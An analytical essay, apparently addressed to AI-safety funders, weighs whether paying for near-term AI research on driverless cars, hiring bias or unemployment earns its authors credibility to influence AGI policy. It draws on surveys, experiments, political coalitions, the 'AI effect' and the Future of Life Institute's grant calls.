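A narrow system can also eliminate an occupation without AGI or a solution to alignment. Waymo's cars can only drive, but they already provide more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae, and officials in some large cities cite the loss of driving jobs as a reason to keep them out.

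This doesn't make unemployment research a good grant for a funder worried about AGI, because governments, central banks, universities, payroll firms and AI companies already study the labour market and hold the data. Another estimate of how many jobs AI has displaced would very probably appear without the funder's money. Planning for fast, large job losses is less likely to be done without a grant, because a finance ministry has little reason to plan for a shock that its own forecasts don't include. A funder could pay a few economists and tax lawyers to work out what a government should do if a tenth of its country's office workers lost their jobs within two years, and how it would pay for that while income-tax receipts were falling.

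## Whether domain work earns credibility on AGI

A plan for sudden mass unemployment wouldn't help anyone align an AGI, but if a finance minister came to rely on it, the people who wrote it might later get a meeting about AGI. The credibility argument rests on the hope of such access, which requires four things to happen.

1. **The work is good.** Specialists in cars, hiring or labour markets think well of it, whether or not they care about AGI.
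2. **A relevant audience notices.** The audience has to include people who could do something about AGI.
3. **The audience trusts the authors on AGI as well.** Respect for someone's study of crashes has to extend to their opinions about systems that don't exist yet.
4. **The authors use the trust before it fades.** Officials change jobs, governments lose elections, and people may stop thinking of the domain as AI at all.

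A funder can check the quality of the work by asking specialists, and the attention it gets by looking for requests for advice or invitations to give evidence. It's much harder to check whether people who trust the applicants on cars will also trust them on AGI, and applicants may present admiration for their work as proof of this.

The chances of each step succeeding also multiply. Suppose a funder gives the work an 80% chance of being good, a 50% chance of then reaching the right people, a 30% chance of then earning their trust on AGI, and a 50% chance of its authors then using that trust in time. The chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. These figures are invented, but none looks very pessimistic. A 6% chance of influence could still be worth paying for, but the funder should compare it with paying somebody to talk to the same people about AGI directly.

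It also matters whose trust the work is meant to earn. AI researchers can change how developers build systems, and they mostly respect technical results. Officials can change the rules, and they want advice they can use this year. The public can make politicians care about a subject, but few voters will read a paper on it.

### Officials

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of CSER, the Cambridge centre, made part of the case for the credibility argument in the comments under Larks's 2018 review. He discussed a report on malicious uses of AI that he and researchers from several other organisations had published that year, which dealt mainly with near-term problems such as automated hacking. He said the report had strongly influenced the debate and had also let him and his co-authors introduce principles that might matter as more powerful AI approached. These covered the responsibilities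 of research leaders, security, when to publish openly, and how to keep track of hardware.

Later events give this some support. Miles Brundage, one of the report's lead authors, joined OpenAI in 2018, and in February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. But several of the authors were already working on AGI risk, and they put existing ideas into a report that people worried about hackers would read, without first spending years becoming authorities on hacking. A funder who finds this example persuasive could pay an AGI researcher to contribute to a near-term report, which costs far less than a near-term research programme.

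Cullen O'Keefe, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, made a related argument about careers on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that people who can't immediately get a job on long-term AI issues can do useful work in general AI policy and build skills and contacts there. He listed subjects that matter in both areas, including interpretability, labour economics, cybersecurity and the automation of government.

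That seems like good advice for someone whose alternative is to leave the field. A funder usually has more options, such as paying the same person to work on AGI policy now. The person also keeps the contacts and may take them anywhere. O'Keefe's argument is therefore a better case for fellowships and training than for a grant for a particular study of hiring software.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is the largest attempt to build this kind of expertise. Open Philanthropy launched it in 2019 with $55 million over five years, partly because it wanted governments to have well-informed advisers as AI became more powerful. CSET's staff mostly studied topics that security officials already cared about, such as computer chips and Chinese research. Jason Matheny, its founding director, joined the White House in 2021 and took over RAND, a large policy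 research institute, in 2022. Saif Khan, who had written for CSET about export controls on chipmaking equipment, also joined the White House.

The influence did reach rules on powerful AI. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Politico later reported that RAND, which had also received Open Philanthropy money, had helped shape the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

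CSET is probably the best example of a funder buying credibility with officials, but it's a poor guide to how much credibility a study of cyclists would earn. Matheny had run a research agency for the American intelligence services before CSET existed, so security officials already trusted him. Chips are also more relevant to AGI than road junctions are, because every large model runs on them.

Officials sometimes seem readier to hear about present problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they mustn't distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks it named included cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. A group with useful advice on cyberattacks would have had an easier time with this committee than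 one that wanted to talk only about extinction. But the committee was sceptical about extinction itself, though it accepted that catastrophe couldn't be ruled out, so a cybersecurity expert who had earned its respect might have got the same answer on that subject.

AGI researchers have also reached officials without help from domain work. According to *Big bang, low bar*, people were discussing existential risk from AI in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, probably did more to prompt these discussions than anyone's research on hiring software. Not everyone who heard the warnings believed them, and *Nature* published an editorial that year telling people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Still, a funder can't assume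 that AGI groups need a reputation in another subject before a government will meet with them.

### AI researchers

Larks wanted to persuade AI researchers more than officials. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came fairly close to testing what persuades them. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Each was randomly assigned one of four readings:

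- a passage on alignment by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook;
- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general;
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
- a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their concern rose slightly, but Field found that no reading had a statistically significant effect. Participants rated Russell's passage the most convincing.

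The readings differed in argument and tone as well as author, so people may have preferred what Russell wrote rather than responded to his name. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 per reading, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference between readings. Russell is also known for work on AI in general, so even a clear result in his favour wouldn't show that expertise in one domain earns credibility on AGI.

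Field also describes about 100 interviews that Vael Gates held with AI experts in 2022. Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by their peers to philosophical material. So a new method for finding hidden bias in a model is more likely to impress them than a study of unemployment. But such a method may well also help align AGI, which would give funders a reason to pay for it apart from credibility.

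Reputation might also need to carry over between AI ethics, where most research on bias happens, and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose survey found that the two fields mostly ignore each other, also found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field. Most of the rest mention it only in passing. Of the ethics papers that mention safety, 5.5% reject its approach outright, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that mention ethics.

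These figures depend on a language model's judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers and at first agreed with the model only moderately. They then reread the disputed cases alongside the model's reasons and changed their minds where they found those reasons convincing. This raised agreement, but it could also have led them to adopt the model's mistakes.

They found that about 31% of the papers that seriously try to connect the two fields deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the papers that ignore the other field. None of the 59 connecting papers deals with resistance to attacks, although 20% of the papers that ignore the other field do. A funder who wants to reach readers in both fields therefore has a better chance with work on whose values a model should follow than with work on making image classifiers harder to fool.

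Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and found that 58% pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. They conclude that the link between the fields is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors and has little to do with the divide between the fields.

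Another of their results is clearer evidence of separation. Co-author chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random.

Neither of these studies measures credibility, because people trust many researchers they have never written a paper with and cite work they think is wrong. A funder could still ask applicants which people in the other field already work with them.

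### The public

The best experiments on public opinion test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of these, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

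The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

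In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment showed no such difference.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking this study as proof that the common complaint about distraction is false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature cannot debate two bills at once as easily as a reader can worry about two problems.

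The study is reassuring but indirect evidence for the credibility argument. It suggests that a researcher on bias can work with an AGI group without making the public care less about bias. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about risks, not trust in the people who warn of them, and they report how AGI warnings affect opinions about present harms. The credibility argument depends on something closer to the reverse effect, that good work on present harms makes people take the same researchers' AGI warnings more seriously.

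Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, studied which messages make people want to act. They work in advocacy and communications and want more public pressure for AI regulation. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 random sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

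Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children, so that AI becomes a bigger political issue and voters demand rules that reduce its risks. But they didn't test whether people who join a campaign about jobs go on to support rules about AGI. Someone who signs a petition about children and chatbots may be satisfied with a law on that issue alone. Another possible problem is that people in their focus groups who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

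None of these studies measured how much people would trust an expert on cars or hiring who started talking about AGI, and I know of no study that has. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing everyone the same short warning about AGI but describing its author to some people as an expert on hiring bias, to others as an AGI researcher, and to the rest simply as a computer scientist. With about 400 people per group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. They could ask again six months later to see how quickly the trust fades. A funder considering spending millions of dollars on domain work to gain credibility should probably pay for this experiment first.

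### Joint campaigns over state laws

Groups concerned about present harms and groups concerned about AGI have recently taken the same side in several American political fights. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws about AI. Encode and the Future of Life Institute, which both want rules for the most powerful systems, opposed the ban. So did children's advocates, civil-rights groups, unions, musicians and 40 state attorneys general. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

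The AGI groups got the result they wanted, but their opinions on AGI probably had little to do with it. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who abandoned a compromise shortly before the vote, said the compromise would let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". The result still mattered for AGI safety because it left California free to pass a law on the most capable models that September. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the developers it covers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

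An alliance can therefore produce a result without anyone's credibility in another field transferring to AGI. Senators who cared about children didn't have to trust anybody on AGI, since one vote served both purposes. A funder who wants this kind of result could pay an organiser to bring the groups together. That would probably cost less than paying an AGI group to become expert in child safety, and the children's charities are more convincing on the subject.

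Encode's own history fits the credibility argument better. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, while still at school, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-assessment algorithms. This was domain work, concerned mainly with racial bias. By 2024 Encode was a sponsor of a California bill about catastrophic risks from AI. The governor vetoed that bill, and Encode then sponsored the law that passed in 2025.

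Encode's early campaigns presumably helped it to be taken seriously in Sacramento. But it also had experienced co-sponsors and a determined state senator, Scott Wiener, and nobody can test how the campaign would have gone without Encode's earlier work on bail. A funder in 2020 would also have had no good way to know that these teenagers would take up AGI.

The alliance has had less success in protecting all its members' causes, and the strong case for protecting children evidently didn't help the others. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked for a proposal to Congress to override many of them. He exempted child-safety laws from that proposal, but not laws about catastrophic risk. He also singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination for criticism.

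AGI groups have moved further into domain work. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with it on the dangers of AI companion apps. The project includes training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. It gives the institute regular contact with state officials, which supports part of the credibility argument. The rest depends on whether those officials also consult the institute about AGI.

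### Competition for money, people and attention

Domain work might reduce an AGI group's influence if it takes resources the group needs. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018), an alignment researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thought the two kinds of work competed very little.

She argued that the main donors to AGI safety, such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk, would be unlikely to fund safety work that didn't apply to advanced AI, so their grants didn't take money away from work on present problems. She compared the two sources of funding to two growing pies that hardly overlap.

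This is a good answer to the accusation that AGI research takes money from research on bias. It doesn't help a funder considering domain work, because the two pools of funding stay separate only while AGI donors follow something like Larks's rule.

Krakovna made a similar argument about people. They tend to work on bias if they care most about social justice and on superintelligence if they care most about the distant future, so neither field takes many recruits from the other. In 2018 AGI safety was also too small to draw much talent from other fields. That's less reassuring now that both fields want people who can run experiments on the same general-purpose models. Domain work also takes time within each organisation. If the director of a small AGI group works on hiring software two days a week to build a reputation, the group's most experienced person has that much less time for AGI.

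Krakovna did see a conflict over media attention, because articles about superintelligence were mostly alarmist and had led some AI researchers to dismiss the real arguments. She would have been happy for journalists to write only about today's systems. This might well have improved the reputation of AGI safety among researchers. But if domain researchers want to use their credibility with the public, they have to mention AGI at some point, which they would never do under her arrangement.

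Krakovna also thought the two kinds of work help each other, since both benefit when AI researchers get used to thinking about the effects of what they build. She gave interpretability as an example of a subject important to both. This is a better reason to fund work on shared technical problems than to fund domain work in general.

### Costs to credibility

In 2021 Larks called this strategy "somewhat disingenuous", and it could also backfire. If a group studies unemployment to gain influence over AGI policy and doesn't say so, people who find out may trust it less on both subjects. Something like this happened in Washington in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The article quoted critics who feared that the fellows would direct Congress towards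 remote catastrophes and away from present harms. Horizon denied promoting a particular view, but attention had turned to who was funding the fellows.

The obvious remedy is for a group to be open about its motives. It can say on its website that it studies hiring software because unfair hiring is bad, and that it also worries about AGI. This will put some people off, but a reputation that depends on their not knowing isn't worth much. The funder can make this disclosure a condition of the grant. It should also ask whether the applicants would still want to do the work if it brought them no influence, since people bored by a subject seldom become good at it.

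Larks also worried that companies could use near-term work to deflect questions about AGI. In 2021 this was still only "interesting speculation", and Larks named no company that had done it. The EU's experience is some evidence against the worry, because rules on general-purpose models there followed concern about particular uses of AI.

The risk probably depends on who funds the work. A company that funds its own ethics programme can cite it when regulators ask questions, whereas an independent group can object publicly if a company uses its work this way. Conversely, a company can talk about superintelligence to avoid questions about the product it sells now.

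Politics can also change the value of a reputation quickly. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A researcher who had spent years on algorithmic bias in the hope of advising the institute about AGI would then have had the wrong expertise, while a colleague who worked on cyberattacks would have been in demand.

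In the United States, "AI safety" and "AI fairness" both lost favour in 2025. *Wired* reported in March that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had removed both from the skills it wanted from outside partners, and had asked those partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the government turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. So working directly on AGI safety did not protect against a change of government either.

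These reversals are a stronger argument against relying on bias research for influence than against domain work as a whole. The British institute set up a new team on criminal misuse of AI when it dropped bias, and Trump's order of December 2025 spared child safety. A funder who wants lasting influence could choose subjects that both main parties care about, though these are likely to have other funders.

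The funder could also spread the money among audiences whose priorities don't all change at once. American states kept passing AI laws after the federal government lost interest, and courts still hear discrimination cases regardless of the president's views. Before paying for a reputation with one government, it's worth asking the applicant who else would listen if that government lost the next election.

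## Whether solved problems stop counting as AI

A change of government can make a reputation less useful overnight. Larks had a slower loss in mind, through the AI effect. For that to defeat the credibility argument, three things have to happen:

1. Machines come to do the task reliably.
2. The people whose opinion matters then stop calling it AI.
3. The experts on that task lose their standing on AI along with the label.

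### Where the idea comes from

In *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI, Pamela McCorduck called this pattern an "odd paradox". Fields that found a use for a successful AI program soon absorbed it, which left AI researchers with only the problems they hadn't solved.

People usually sum this up as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and credit the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler corrected the quotation in an online *CV*, writing that he had said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" in about 1970. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so anything a machine or an animal can do has to be something other than intelligence.

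The misquotation changes the meaning of Tesler's claim, which was about intelligence. Someone can deny that a chess computer is intelligent and still call it AI, much as people call a plastic plant an artificial plant without thinking it's alive. Larks's reply depends on the misquoted version, in which a solved task loses the name "AI" as well.

Others have offered different explanations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once people understand a system, they tend to call it "just computation". In 2006 Nick Bostrom put more weight on familiarity, saying that people often stop calling a technology AI once it is useful and common. Robotaxis are becoming common in some cities, but they rely on neural networks that even their engineers can't fully explain, so they should keep the AI label longer if Brooks is right than if Bostrom is.

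### Chess, text and speech

Chess is the standard example. For decades people took good chess as a sign of intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the book that made Tesler's saying famous, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. It couldn't do anything else, and critics said it had won by brute force.

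Some philosophers argue that relabelling can reflect a real distinction, even though it looks like moving the goalposts, and chess is a good example. Hofstadter's guess that chess required general intelligence was reasonable but wrong, and people who had shared it were right to change their minds. Justified or not, the relabelling still disadvantages a chess expert who hoped to advise on AI, because chess no longer counts as AI.

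Text recognition fits McCorduck's account better. In the 1990s researchers at Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and banks bought them as part of their cheque-processing equipment. Few people who photograph a cheque with their phone today would say they had used AI. Speech recognition is a mixed case. Dictation became an ordinary feature of phones, but the voice assistants built on it were still called AI, at least for a while.

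Some of the relabelling happened for reasons other than success. During the "AI winters", when funding dried up after disappointing results, researchers avoided the term because it put funders off. The label can also come back. Journalists readily described DeepMind's AlphaZero as AI when it taught itself chess by playing against itself in 2017, twenty years after Deep Blue had supposedly stopped chess from counting as AI.

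### Which domains can be solved at all

Of Larks's three examples, only cars fit the theory well. Waymo's crash record suggests that driving in ordinary city traffic is close to solved, though its trouble with school buses and roadworks shows that the whole task isn't. The public is less convinced. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% of Americans would be uncomfortable riding in one, though people who had done so were much more at ease. When YouGov asked how AI compares with people who drive for a living, 54% said it was worse and 31% said it was at least as good. If people drop the AI label only when they think machines have mastered a task, driving is still some way from losing it.

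The idea that solved problems stop counting as AI is harder to apply to bias. People don't agree on whom an employer should interview, so it's unclear what solving bias in hiring software would mean. An employer might come to treat the software as ordinary office equipment, but a rejected applicant could still sue over it.

Unemployment is different because it can result from machines doing tasks well, so an economist who studies it becomes more relevant as AI improves. People may stop thinking of automated bookkeeping as AI, but they are unlikely to forget that it put bookkeepers out of work. So even if Larks is right about the AI effect, it threatens the credibility of car experts much more than that of labour economists.

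### What people call AI

Several American surveys give some idea of which technologies people call AI. Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial intelligence* (2019) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, taken before chatbots were widely used. YouGov polled 1,000 people in August 2023. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, written for Gallup, analyses answers that nearly 4,000 people gave in late 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 people in February.

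| Survey | What people had to answer | Driverless cars | Everyday software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | "Which of the following technologies, if any, uses artificial intelligence (AI)?", with ten to choose from | 56% | Under half for Google Search, Google Translate, and Netflix or Amazon recommendations |
| YouGov, 2023 | Whether each of ten technologies is an example of AI | 69% | 46% for a fitness tracker |
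| Gallup (Maese) | Whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days | Not among the products listed | 36% said yes, but 99% had used at least one of six listed products |
| Pew Research Center | The first type of AI that comes to mind | Under 0.5% | 3% for search engines, 2% for virtual assistants |

Most people said driverless cars were AI when asked directly. The share may not have risen between the first two surveys, because people tick fewer items on a list than they accept when they judge each one separately. It is also weak evidence about whether people stop counting driverless cars as AI once they work, since hardly anyone had ridden in one by 2023, and only 5% of Americans had by February 2026. A more useful survey would repeat the 2023 question in Phoenix and San Francisco, where robotaxis are common, and in a city that has none.

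The figures for everyday software seem to support Larks more. In the chapter *General attitudes toward AI*, Zhang and Dafoe give three possible explanations for them. Some people may have hurried through the survey, since even among those asked about robotics only 68% ticked industrial robots. Others may not have known that the products used AI. The third possibility is the AI effect, but that requires people to have once thought of the products as AI, and most probably never thought of Google Search that way. The same chapter reports that 63% recognised virtual assistants as AI and 55% recognised smart speakers. Both were in many homes by then, so being common evidently wasn't enough to stop people from seeing them as AI.

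Gallup's result has the same problem. It defined AI as computer systems "able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Half the respondents said they hadn't used an AI product that week and 14% weren't sure, and the headline claim that 64% don't realise they use AI combines the two. Of those who said no, 87% had used at least three of the six listed products, but in most of these, such as weather apps and online shops, users don't see the AI. The 35% of people who said they hadn't used AI but had used an assistant such as Siri or Alexa are more interesting, because some of them may once have thought of Siri as AI and stopped. A single survey can't distinguish them from people who never thought about it.

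If ignorance is the main explanation, people should recognise more AI as they hear more about it. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who have heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, though Pew slightly changed the introduction to the question in the final year. Translation may be a task that people have started to call AI again. Most people in the 2019 report didn't think that Google Translate used AI, but in the YouGov poll that compared AI with professionals, 65% said AI was at least as good as people at translating. This is only weak evidence, because the poll's wording told them that AI translates, but they had no trouble thinking of a task that machines do well as something AI does.

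The answers to Pew's open question point to a different danger for the car expert. When asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% of respondents named chatbots and almost nobody named driverless cars. People may still count the cars as AI, but they think of something else first. For a funder, the result could be much the same as the one Larks predicted, because a minister who wants advice on AI will ask for somebody who understands chatbots. But the cause is the success of chatbots, which would have had this effect even if driverless cars had never worked. This is another reason to prefer domain work on products built from language models.

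### Experiments on what makes people special

Psychologists have tested something closer to Tesler's original claim. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who listed 20 human traits. Ten were traits that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten were distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and holding beliefs. About 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each trait is to being human.

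Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits higher but, to the researchers' surprise, didn't rate logic or language lower. On Tesler's account, people protect their special status by deciding that whatever machines can do was never the important part. These readers may have protected it by valuing the distinctively human traits more. Santoro and Monin found the same pattern across studies with nearly 5,000 participants. They ran all the studies before ChatGPT became well known, and they wonder whether regular chatbot users still feel threatened.

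A later paper, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025), did find a fall. In its first experiment, 240 Chinese participants were split into three groups. One read that robots such as ChatGPT had become highly capable of thinking and acting, one read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner were still primitive, and one read nothing. They then rated abilities such as planning and communication from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 after the text about capable robots, 5.20 after the text about primitive robots and 5.01 with no text. A second experiment with 350 people again found lower ratings for thinking and acting, but no change for feelings and desires. People who read about capable robots also felt more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring, which accounted for part of the effect.

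The researchers suggest that the two sets of results differ because Santoro and Monin's list of shared traits included things machines have long done, such as arithmetic and detecting sounds. The rating scale may also matter. Someone who has just learned that robots can plan might move their rating of planning towards the robot end because it now seems essential to robots, without thinking it any less essential to people.

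Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that after reading a language model's responses, people thought the abilities to act and to feel were less uniquely human, and rated their own abilities more highly. This fits Tesler's claim even less well, because people seem to have accepted that a machine could share these abilities instead of redefining them to exclude it.

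There is decent evidence that news about AI changes what people value in themselves, but the evidence on how those values change is mixed. None of these experiments tested whether people stopped calling anything AI, which is the question that matters to Larks.

### Mathematicians and understanding

A more public example came from mathematics in September 2026, when a group of Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said the real goal is understanding.

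This resembles the AI effect, since machines reached a target and the experts said that the target wasn't the point. It differs because the medallists don't deny what AI has done, and their goal isn't new. William Thurston, who also won the Fields Medal, argued in 1994 that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding and that proofs are a means to it. Mathematicians had similar complaints in 1976, when a computer helped prove that four colours are enough for any map.

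The medallists' statement most closely matches Santoro and Monin's finding, because it emphasizes something other than solving problems. The medallists also have an interest in the answer, because their standing comes largely from solving hard problems. A better test will come if AI systems get good at explaining proofs. If mathematicians then decide that understanding was never the goal either, Tesler will have been right about them. For Larks's purposes, the statement counts slightly against the theory, because machines have made enormous progress in mathematics and nobody in the field has stopped calling them AI.

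### Companies and the law

Companies had good reasons to avoid the term "AI" during an AI winter, but now they have good reasons to use it, sometimes falsely. In March 2024 two American investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about using AI. Carmakers also use the label. Awan (2026) reports that a survey of European drivers for the Chinese carmaker Xpeng presented driver assistance as AI and asked about "physical AI".

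Pollsters and journalists also still treat driving as an AI task. Bishop lists driverless cars among the technologies that use AI. In a March 2026 poll, CBS News asked people whether they would want AI driving their taxi, and YouGov found that 57% would definitely not let AI drive their family on the highway without human oversight. This is better evidence of how pollsters talk than of how the public does, but people who no longer thought of driving as AI would find the questions odd.

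This could change if investors lose interest and "AI" becomes an embarrassing word again. AGI researchers would then suffer along with the car experts, and the car experts' work on a narrow domain wouldn't be the cause.

Legal definitions of AI are more stable than informal ones. The EU's AI Act covers any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. American federal law has had a similar definition since 2020. Neither requires the system to be general, new or impressive, so software that screens job applicants can legally be AI even if its users think of it as a filter.

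In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on what the EU AI Act's definition of AI leaves out. One example is a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by fixed rules, which is roughly how Deep Blue worked. The Commission excluded it because of its method. The guidelines don't exclude a system because it works well, so a driving system that learned from data is still covered even if it drives well.

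AI officials don't regulate everything that the law counts as AI. The Act leaves most requirements for self-driving cars to the EU's existing vehicle rules, so an expert on self-driving safety will spend more time with transport regulators than with the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. This is the absorption into another field that McCorduck described, and it happened while everybody still agreed that the cars were AI. A funder who wants influence over AGI policy should worry more about this than about whether the work is called AI, and can check by asking which officials would read the applicant's work.

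### Whether credibility goes with the label

Even if people stopped thinking of driverless cars as AI, the researchers who studied them would still have their publications, contacts and whatever they learned about making complicated systems safe. Larks's reply depends on the audience trusting these researchers because of their subject, but people often trust a person or an institution and keep doing so after the subject has changed.

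Yann LeCun led much of the Bell Labs work on reading cheques. Cheque readers came to be seen as bank equipment, but LeCun remained prominent in AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and ran AI research at Facebook. Politicians and journalists often ask for his opinion on AGI, and he usually tells them that fears of extinction are overblown, so lasting credibility doesn't always help an AGI-safety funder. Institutions can keep their credibility too. DeepMind became famous for mastering Atari games and Go, and people still saw it as an AI company after that work was finished.

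Both examples make the argument look stronger than it is. LeCun and DeepMind kept their standing by building newer AI, and most of the engineers who worked on cheque readers didn't become public authorities. LeCun and DeepMind also built the technology, whereas a safety funder would mostly be paying people to study its harms.

Joy Buolamwini, who audited face-analysis software, is closer to that case. In 2022 Microsoft began withdrawing its gender-guessing feature, one of the products she became known for auditing, and in June 2023 President Biden still invited her to a meeting about AI in general. But face recognition is still called AI, so her career doesn't show what happens when a technology loses that label. She also used the meeting to talk about present harms.

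These cases suggest that people who keep moving to newer systems keep their standing, while specialists who stay with older ones risk losing it. An applicant who plans to spend the next fifteen years studying how cars handle junctions is unlikely to influence AGI. Someone who studies cars now but has already begun testing general-purpose agents has a better chance.

Influence is still useful if it's temporary, so it also matters when a problem stops counting as AI. Suppose a group needs three years to become influential, the decisions it wants to influence are spread evenly over the next seven years, and self-driving cars stop being called AI three years into those seven. If the group then loses all its influence, it will still have had three-sevenths (43%) of what it hoped for. If it keeps half its influence from then on, it will have had five-sevenths (71%). Someone who expects AGI within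 a few years has even less reason to worry about whether people will still call robotaxis AI in the 2030s.

The calculation only works if the group uses its influence as soon as it has some. A group that plans to say nothing about AGI until it's fully established in its domain is taking the risk that Larks described, so a funder should ask when the applicant plans to raise the subject, and with whom.

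## How funders have drawn the line

A foundation that invites proposals from hundreds of strangers has to explain in writing what counts as relevant to AGI, because it can't question each applicant in person as a donor with a handful of applicants can. Loose wording can cost it a lot of money. The Future of Life Institute has tried two versions of this explanation.

### The Future of Life Institute's two calls

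In January 2015 Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute offered about $6 million of this in a first round. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) invited proposals for anything that would make AI more robust or beneficial, as opposed to more capable. Reviewers would give priority to work on advanced AI, and would also favour work on near-term problems if the solutions were "likely to be important first steps toward long-term solutions". Suggested topics included legal liability for autonomous systems, how a driverless car should weigh a small risk of injury against expensive damage, and how a society with little employment could flourish.

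This resembles Larks's rule, except that the institute only preferred work with read-through, whereas Larks would generally refuse anything without it.

Nearly 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant program. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than money. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, put the total at about $7 million for 37 teams. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million.

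The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes several winning projects that were close to the line. Stefano Ermon's summary began with self-driving cars, which have to estimate whether a pedestrian will cross or another car will change lanes. Ermon wanted methods that guarantee how accurate such estimates are, which would be useful well beyond cars. André Platzer had a tool for proving that machines are safe, which had already been tried on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Platzer proposed extending it to machines that rely on AI. Both projects could plausibly pass Larks's test.

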